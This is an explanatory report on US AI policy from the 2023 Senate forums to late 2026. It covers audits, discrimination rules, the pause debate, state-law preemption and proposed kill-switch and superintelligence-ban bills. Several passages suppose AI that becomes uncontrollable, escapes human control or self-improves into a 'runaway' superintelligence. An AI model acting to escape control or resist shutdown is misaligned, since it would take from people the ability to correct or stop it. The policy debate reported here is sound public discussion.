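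Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist, published a manifesto a week before the forum. In it he wrote that a pause in AI development that leads to preventable deaths "is a form of murder", according to Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023). Miller said the manifesto appeared to equate regulation with murder, but the line Axios quotes is about pausing. Andreessen's argument is serious where AI can clearly save lives, because some patients die each month that a better cancer test is delayed. It is a weak argument against auditing hiring software, and unsafe medical AI could also kill people.

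Nelson's Paris speech contains a partial answer to Andreessen. She said it is "not inevitable" that AI will bring great public benefits, and that markets alone will not produce them. On this view, faster development does not by itself get a cancer test to the people who need it.

Max Tegmark agreed with Nelson that regulation can help innovation, but wanted far more of it. *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum* (Tegmark, 2023) proposed independent audits and licences for powerful general-purpose systems before release, and would require developers to prove that their systems were suitable. Tegmark also wanted a new federal authority and legal liability for developers.

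Tegmark's main historical example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He argued that better oversight could probably have prevented it, and said that the United States then authorised no new nuclear plants for more than 30 years. But he also blamed "reactionary measures" after the accident for making new plants too expensive. His example supports early, careful regulation, but it also shows that regulation can stifle an industry.

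### The dispute over a pause

In March 2023, Tegmark's Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than 30,000 people signed it. Nelson did not mention the letter in her statement seven months later, but she wrote that "now is not the time to pause" and urged Congress to act instead.

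She did not explain why she opposed a pause, but the rest of her statement suggests two reasons. She hoped AI would help prevent cancer and cut carbon emissions, and a pause might delay both. She also worried most about harms from systems already in use. A pause in training larger models would not have changed the software that was refusing people mortgages or helping police arrest the wrong person.

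Tegmark argued that many headlines had misrepresented the letter. It called for a halt only to the race towards ever larger and less predictable models, not to all AI development, and it urged researchers to make existing systems safer and more accurate. In his statement to the senators, he separated narrow tools and controllable general-purpose systems from "uncontrollable" AI, or superintelligence, which would far exceed human ability at almost every mental task. He thought the first two could deliver nearly all the benefits people hoped for. Superintelligence might wipe out humanity, so he wanted the government to refuse licences for it until there were adequate safeguards.

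That would ban one kind of AI for an unknown length of time, which goes well beyond a six-month pause. Regulators would also face a version of the measurement problem, because they would have to judge whether a system was controllable before anyone had built it. Some opponents of slowing down feared losing ground to China. Tegmark replied that "winning" a race to build something uncontrollable would endanger Americans too.

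Tegmark had little chance to make this case at the event. He told Henshall that he tried to raise the "crazy, reckless race toward superintelligence" but another participant shut him down. He gave a milder-sounding account in the Washington Examiner's *Organizer of AI 'pause' letter warns Congress is not moving fast enough*, saying that a fellow speaker recommended leaving the subject out of that event. Neither article names the speaker or gives that person's side. The speaker may have wanted to keep to the day's topic, since Schumer had already planned a separate session on "doomsday scenarios". Schumer began that session, in December, by asking all 17 participants how likely they thought AI was to cause a catastrophe.

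Nelson and Tegmark disagree less than the word "pause" suggests. Congress could both outlaw discrimination by today's systems and restrict the training of more dangerous ones. Nelson wrote that AI's risks and harms "may get even worse in the future". She later served as a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on AI risks, including loss of human control. Its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had signed the pause letter.

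A pause came up again in June 2026, when Tegmark's institute published a statement on Anthropic. According to the statement's headline, the company had warned about the risks of AI self-improvement and was considering a pause. The institute itself warned of "a runaway to superintelligence".

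## What did Congress and federal agencies do about her requests?

By December 2026 Congress had not passed a general law on any of the five subjects Nelson raised, though it had passed a few narrow ones. Federal agencies adopted strict rules on their own use of AI in 2024, and the Trump administration loosened them a year later. Some states now impose some of the duties she wanted for companies. Since 2025, Republicans in Congress and President Trump have tried several times to override state AI laws.

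The senators who hosted the forums, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, published their conclusions in a 31-page roadmap on 15 May 2024. They mostly ask Senate committees to consider, explore or develop legislation, and they include no draft laws. The roadmap does not link its recommendations to particular participants, so it does not show whether Nelson's statement had any influence.

### The five requests in Congress

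The senators were firmest on privacy. They supported "a strong comprehensive federal data privacy law" that would cover consent, data brokers and how much information companies collect. A draft of the American Privacy Rights Act was already circulating, and its sponsors introduced it in the House in June 2024. The bill would have let people see, correct and delete their data. But a revised version dropped its civil rights protections, so civil rights groups withdrew their support. House Republican leaders also opposed the bill, and the committee cancelled a planned vote. It expired in January 2025. Congress had passed a narrower law in April 2024 that stops data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia and other adversaries, but doesn't limit what an American bank may buy.

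The roadmap encouraged committees to support testing methods and "commercial AI auditing standards", and to work out when the law should require an evaluation before release. Two months later, the Democrat John Hickenlooper and the Republican Shelley Moore Capito introduced the VET AI Act. The bill, which did not pass, would have required the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write voluntary guidelines for independent assessors. That would have met the loosest reading of Nelson's request, but it would not have required companies to undergo audits.

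The Great American AI Act, a House draft from June 2026, was much stricter with a few companies. It would have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Those audits would probably not have covered a firm that sells mortgage-scoring software to banks.

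The senators responded cautiously to Nelson's call for a duty of care, asking committees to consider "whether there is a need for additional standards" to hold AI companies accountable for harm to consumers. In September 2025, the Democrat Dick Durbin and the Republican Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers who failed to take reasonable care in designing them. The bill had not become law by December 2026. Congress did pass a narrower law, the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated fakes, and requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

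The roadmap is weakest on discrimination. The senators wrote that AI should not violate existing antidiscrimination laws, but acknowledged only that "some have concerns about the potential for disparate impact". Disparate impact means that a practice puts one group at a disadvantage without good reason, regardless of intent. The law professor Spencer Overton counted three uses of the word "bias" in the document, two of them in the appendix. His comment appears in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024), a collection of responses for Tech Policy Press.

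Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the AI Civil Rights Act in September 2024 and again in December 2025. The bill would ban discriminatory algorithms in areas such as housing, credit and hiring, and require independent checks of algorithms before and after companies start using them. Neither version passed, and federal policy moved in the opposite direction. In April 2025, Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, the main legal tool against unfair results that nobody intended.

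The roadmap did more to offer smaller companies computing power than to limit large firms. It urged Congress to pass the CREATE AI Act, which would give a permanent legal basis to the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computers and data for researchers. The National Science Foundation has run a pilot of the resource since January 2024. The bill, which predates Nelson's forum, expired in January 2025, and its sponsors had to start again. Courtney Radsch of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, complained that the roadmap did not mention market concentration. It does call for a study of federal laws that affect "the ability of companies of all sizes to compete", but that study would cover regulation rather than the largest companies' power.

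### Spending and safeguards

The senators were much more definite about money. They wanted the government to spend "at least $32 billion per year" on non-defence AI, and to reach that level "as soon as possible". They asked committees to look for gaps in current law on lending, housing and other sensitive uses, and to consider "case-by-case requirements on high-risk uses of AI" only where needed.

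Technology companies mostly welcomed this, unlike most civil society groups. Maya Wiley, who leads a coalition of civil rights organisations and had attended the first forum, said the framework focused "almost solely" on investment that would bolster large technology companies. Roll Call's *Senate AI ‘road map’ potentially a dangerous detour, critics say* (2024) quotes her and reports that the number of organisations lobbying the federal government on AI had nearly tripled in a year, to 460. Five days after the roadmap, the privacy group EPIC (2024) published a rival report with 52 other organisations and advocates. In the report, Friends of the Earth's *Put the Public in the Driver’s Seat*, they objected to committing a huge amount of taxpayers' money "without a vision for how this innovation will serve the public".

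Nelson, one of the critics, credited the senators with seeking bipartisan agreement early, which she said reflected the public's sense of urgency. But she told Miller and Hendrix that a "year-long, closed-door process" had produced something "stripped of our shared values", including corporate accountability and the protection of basic rights. Seven months earlier she had presented agreement on principles as a reason for Congress to act, but she now complained that compromise had weakened those principles before anyone had written a bill. Her list of the Blueprint's protections this time included "human recourse and fallback", which she had left out of her list for the Senate. She still hoped the Senate would improve on the roadmap.

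Schumer replied that the document was balanced. He told reporters that it should "supplement, not supplant" the work of committees, and that the forums had included civil rights groups, trade unions and critics of AI, according to Michigan Public (2024). Martin Heinrich, one of his co-hosts, stressed that the United States led in AI and had to act while it still did, Jalonick (2024) reported for the Associated Press.

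Schumer's point about committees is fair, since four senators could not pass a law alone. Rumman Chowdhury, who attended the first forum, also said that nobody should mistake a guidance document for regulation. But neither point explains why the guidance was specific about money and vague about discrimination. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute went further and called the forums "a stalling tactic". That is harder to accept, because committees kept holding hearings and drafting bills throughout. Schumer also called for "a $32 billion surge in emergency funding" in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks on the Release of the Roadmap*, but that Congress ended without approving it.

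### Rules for the government's own AI

President Biden moved faster than Congress. His executive order of 30 October 2023 required developers of the most powerful new models to notify the government and share the results of safety tests. It also gave federal agencies about 150 tasks. Two days later, OMB published draft rules for agencies' own use of AI.

A House subcommittee examined both documents on 6 December. Its chairwoman, the Republican Nancy Mace, approved of the decision to address specific high-risk uses instead of regulating the technology itself. She also pointed out that the law had required OMB's guidance more than two years earlier. The printed record, the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's *White House Policy on AI* (2024), includes testimony against heavy safeguards from Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation. He said that failing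 to adopt AI fast enough was a greater risk for government than adopting it, and he feared that the order could "hinder" adoption through "excess focus on hypothetical harms".

Hammond gave the example of drug approval. If AI increased the number of new medicines tenfold, the Food and Drug Administration could not keep up without using AI itself, and slow reviews would keep treatments from patients. He supported some safeguards, and praised the order's attention to models that might help someone make biological or cyber weapons.

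The subcommittee's senior Democrat, Gerald Connolly, gave a counterexample. Researchers had trained a system to recognise cancerous skin lesions, and it seemed to work until they found that it was relying on the rulers dermatologists place beside lesions that worry them. A careful test before use can catch such a fault, and a hospital that skipped the test to save time would gain nothing from the system.

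Under OMB's final memorandum, issued in March 2024, AI counted as affecting rights if an agency used it as a main basis for a decision with serious consequences for someone's civil rights, opportunities or access to essential services. OMB presumed this of many uses, including predicting crime, screening job applicants, deciding on loans and detecting fraud in government services. The rules would have covered Michigan's MiDAS system if a federal agency had run it.

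Before using such a system, an agency had to:

- write an assessment of its purpose, expected benefits, risks and data
- test it in conditions close to real use
- have people who had not built it evaluate it
- check whether it discriminated, and reduce any unfair differences it found
- consult the groups it would affect

Once the system was running, the agency had to monitor it and tell people when it had contributed to a decision against them. It also had to offer human review and, where feasible, a way to opt out. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to comply or stop using the system, though they could seek extensions and their chief AI officers could grant waivers. Intelligence agencies and national security systems were exempt.

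The rules do not seem to have stopped agencies from adopting AI. Agencies reported more than 1,700 uses of it in 2024, over twice as many as the year before. Better record-keeping may account for part of the increase, and nobody knows how many more projects agencies would have started without the rules.

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, and OMB replaced the memorandum that April. The new version merges uses that affect rights and uses that affect safety into one category, "high-impact" AI. It emphasizes speed but keeps much of the old system. Agencies must still publish lists of their AI uses, test high-impact systems before using them, assess their effects (including on civil rights), monitor them, and give people human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. But OMB dropped the separate duty to look for and reduce algorithmic discrimination,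 the option for people to refuse the use of AI, and the duty to notify people of decisions against them. Without that notice, people may not know that software was involved or that there is anything to appeal.

### From promises to duties

In their voluntary commitments of 2023, the companies promised to test their models for dangers before release, share what they learned about risks, protect the models from theft, and let outsiders report flaws. They also promised to develop ways to mark AI-generated content, publish their systems' limits, study harms such as bias, and apply AI to major social problems.

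Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the companies on what they had disclosed publicly. Apple had joined in July 2024, bringing the number of companies to sixteen. The average score was 53 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numerical settings that would let a thief run a copy of the model. They averaged 17 per cent, and eleven scored zero. A company that scored zero may protect its weights well but publish nothing about it, which leaves the public unable to check whether it kept its promise.

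Some of these promises have since become law in California. Since January 2026, large developers of the most powerful models have had to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, release information about each new model and report serious safety incidents to the state. They cannot punish employees who warn of catastrophic risks. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. The law does not require independent audits, so the state relies mainly on what developers report. New York has passed a similar law that takes effect in January 2027.

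Other rules are closer to the everyday decisions that concerned Nelson. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against workers or applicants. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law requiring employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants.

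That law shows how easily an audit requirement can fail. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. Many of the others may have been within the law, because employers decide for themselves whether a tool influences hiring enough for the law to apply. An applicant who sees no audit cannot tell whether the employer broke the law, decided that it did not apply, or uses no such tool.

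### Attempts to override state laws

Supporters of a federal override of state AI laws argue that fifty sets of rules would burden companies, especially small ones. Opponents reply that an override would remove the only protections in place, because Congress has passed few of its own. In May 2025 the House approved a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of Trump's budget bill, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Republicans tried again that November, hoping to attach an override to the annual defence bill (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but that attempt also failed.

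Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025. A president cannot repeal state laws by order, so he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws it considered too burdensome. The order named and criticised Colorado's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination. That law included two things Nelson had asked Congress for, a duty of care and protection from discrimination, but Colorado's legislators had already postponed its start to June 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), EPIC has contested every federal move to override state laws since the order and argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase them.

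Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the Great American AI Act, which offered federal audits of the leading developers in exchange for a three-year override of state laws. The override applied to laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). It would therefore have threatened California's rules for developers more directly than state rules on employers' use of hiring software. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, Tech Times reported, and trade unions and consumer groups opposed it. A safety group objected that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

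### Congress at the end of 2026

Members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026, Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Later that month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the most sweeping one, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently outlaw AI far more capable than humans and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. It would also pause advanced AI development, a step Nelson had opposed in 2023. The bill has not become law.

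A narrower, bipartisan bill would require a kill switch for models that cost at least $100 million to train. The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to slow or shut off such a model, with fines of up to $20 million a day, according to James (2026) in *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*. Ted Lieu, the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted Congress to pass shutdown powers before the new members arrived in January, Broadband Breakfast reported in *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026).

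Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and plan many more AI bills. Trahan wants independent experts to test leading models against safety standards, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report. The same report says Trahan wants a law making clear that companies can be liable when their systems cause harm. These proposals overlap with Nelson's requests for audits and a duty of care, though Trahan's tests are for the most advanced models. Schumer, who expects to become majority leader again, put consumers' electricity bills among his priorities because data centres are driving up demand for power. Casar wants AI executives to testify under oath.

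Trump has repeatedly rejected mandatory rules for AI. Before the election he promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Democrats won (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so Democrats would need many Republican votes. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, told Reuters that Democrats could instead add AI rules to bills that Congress has to pass every year. He thought legislation was much more likely than people expected, particularly if an AI system caused a crisis.
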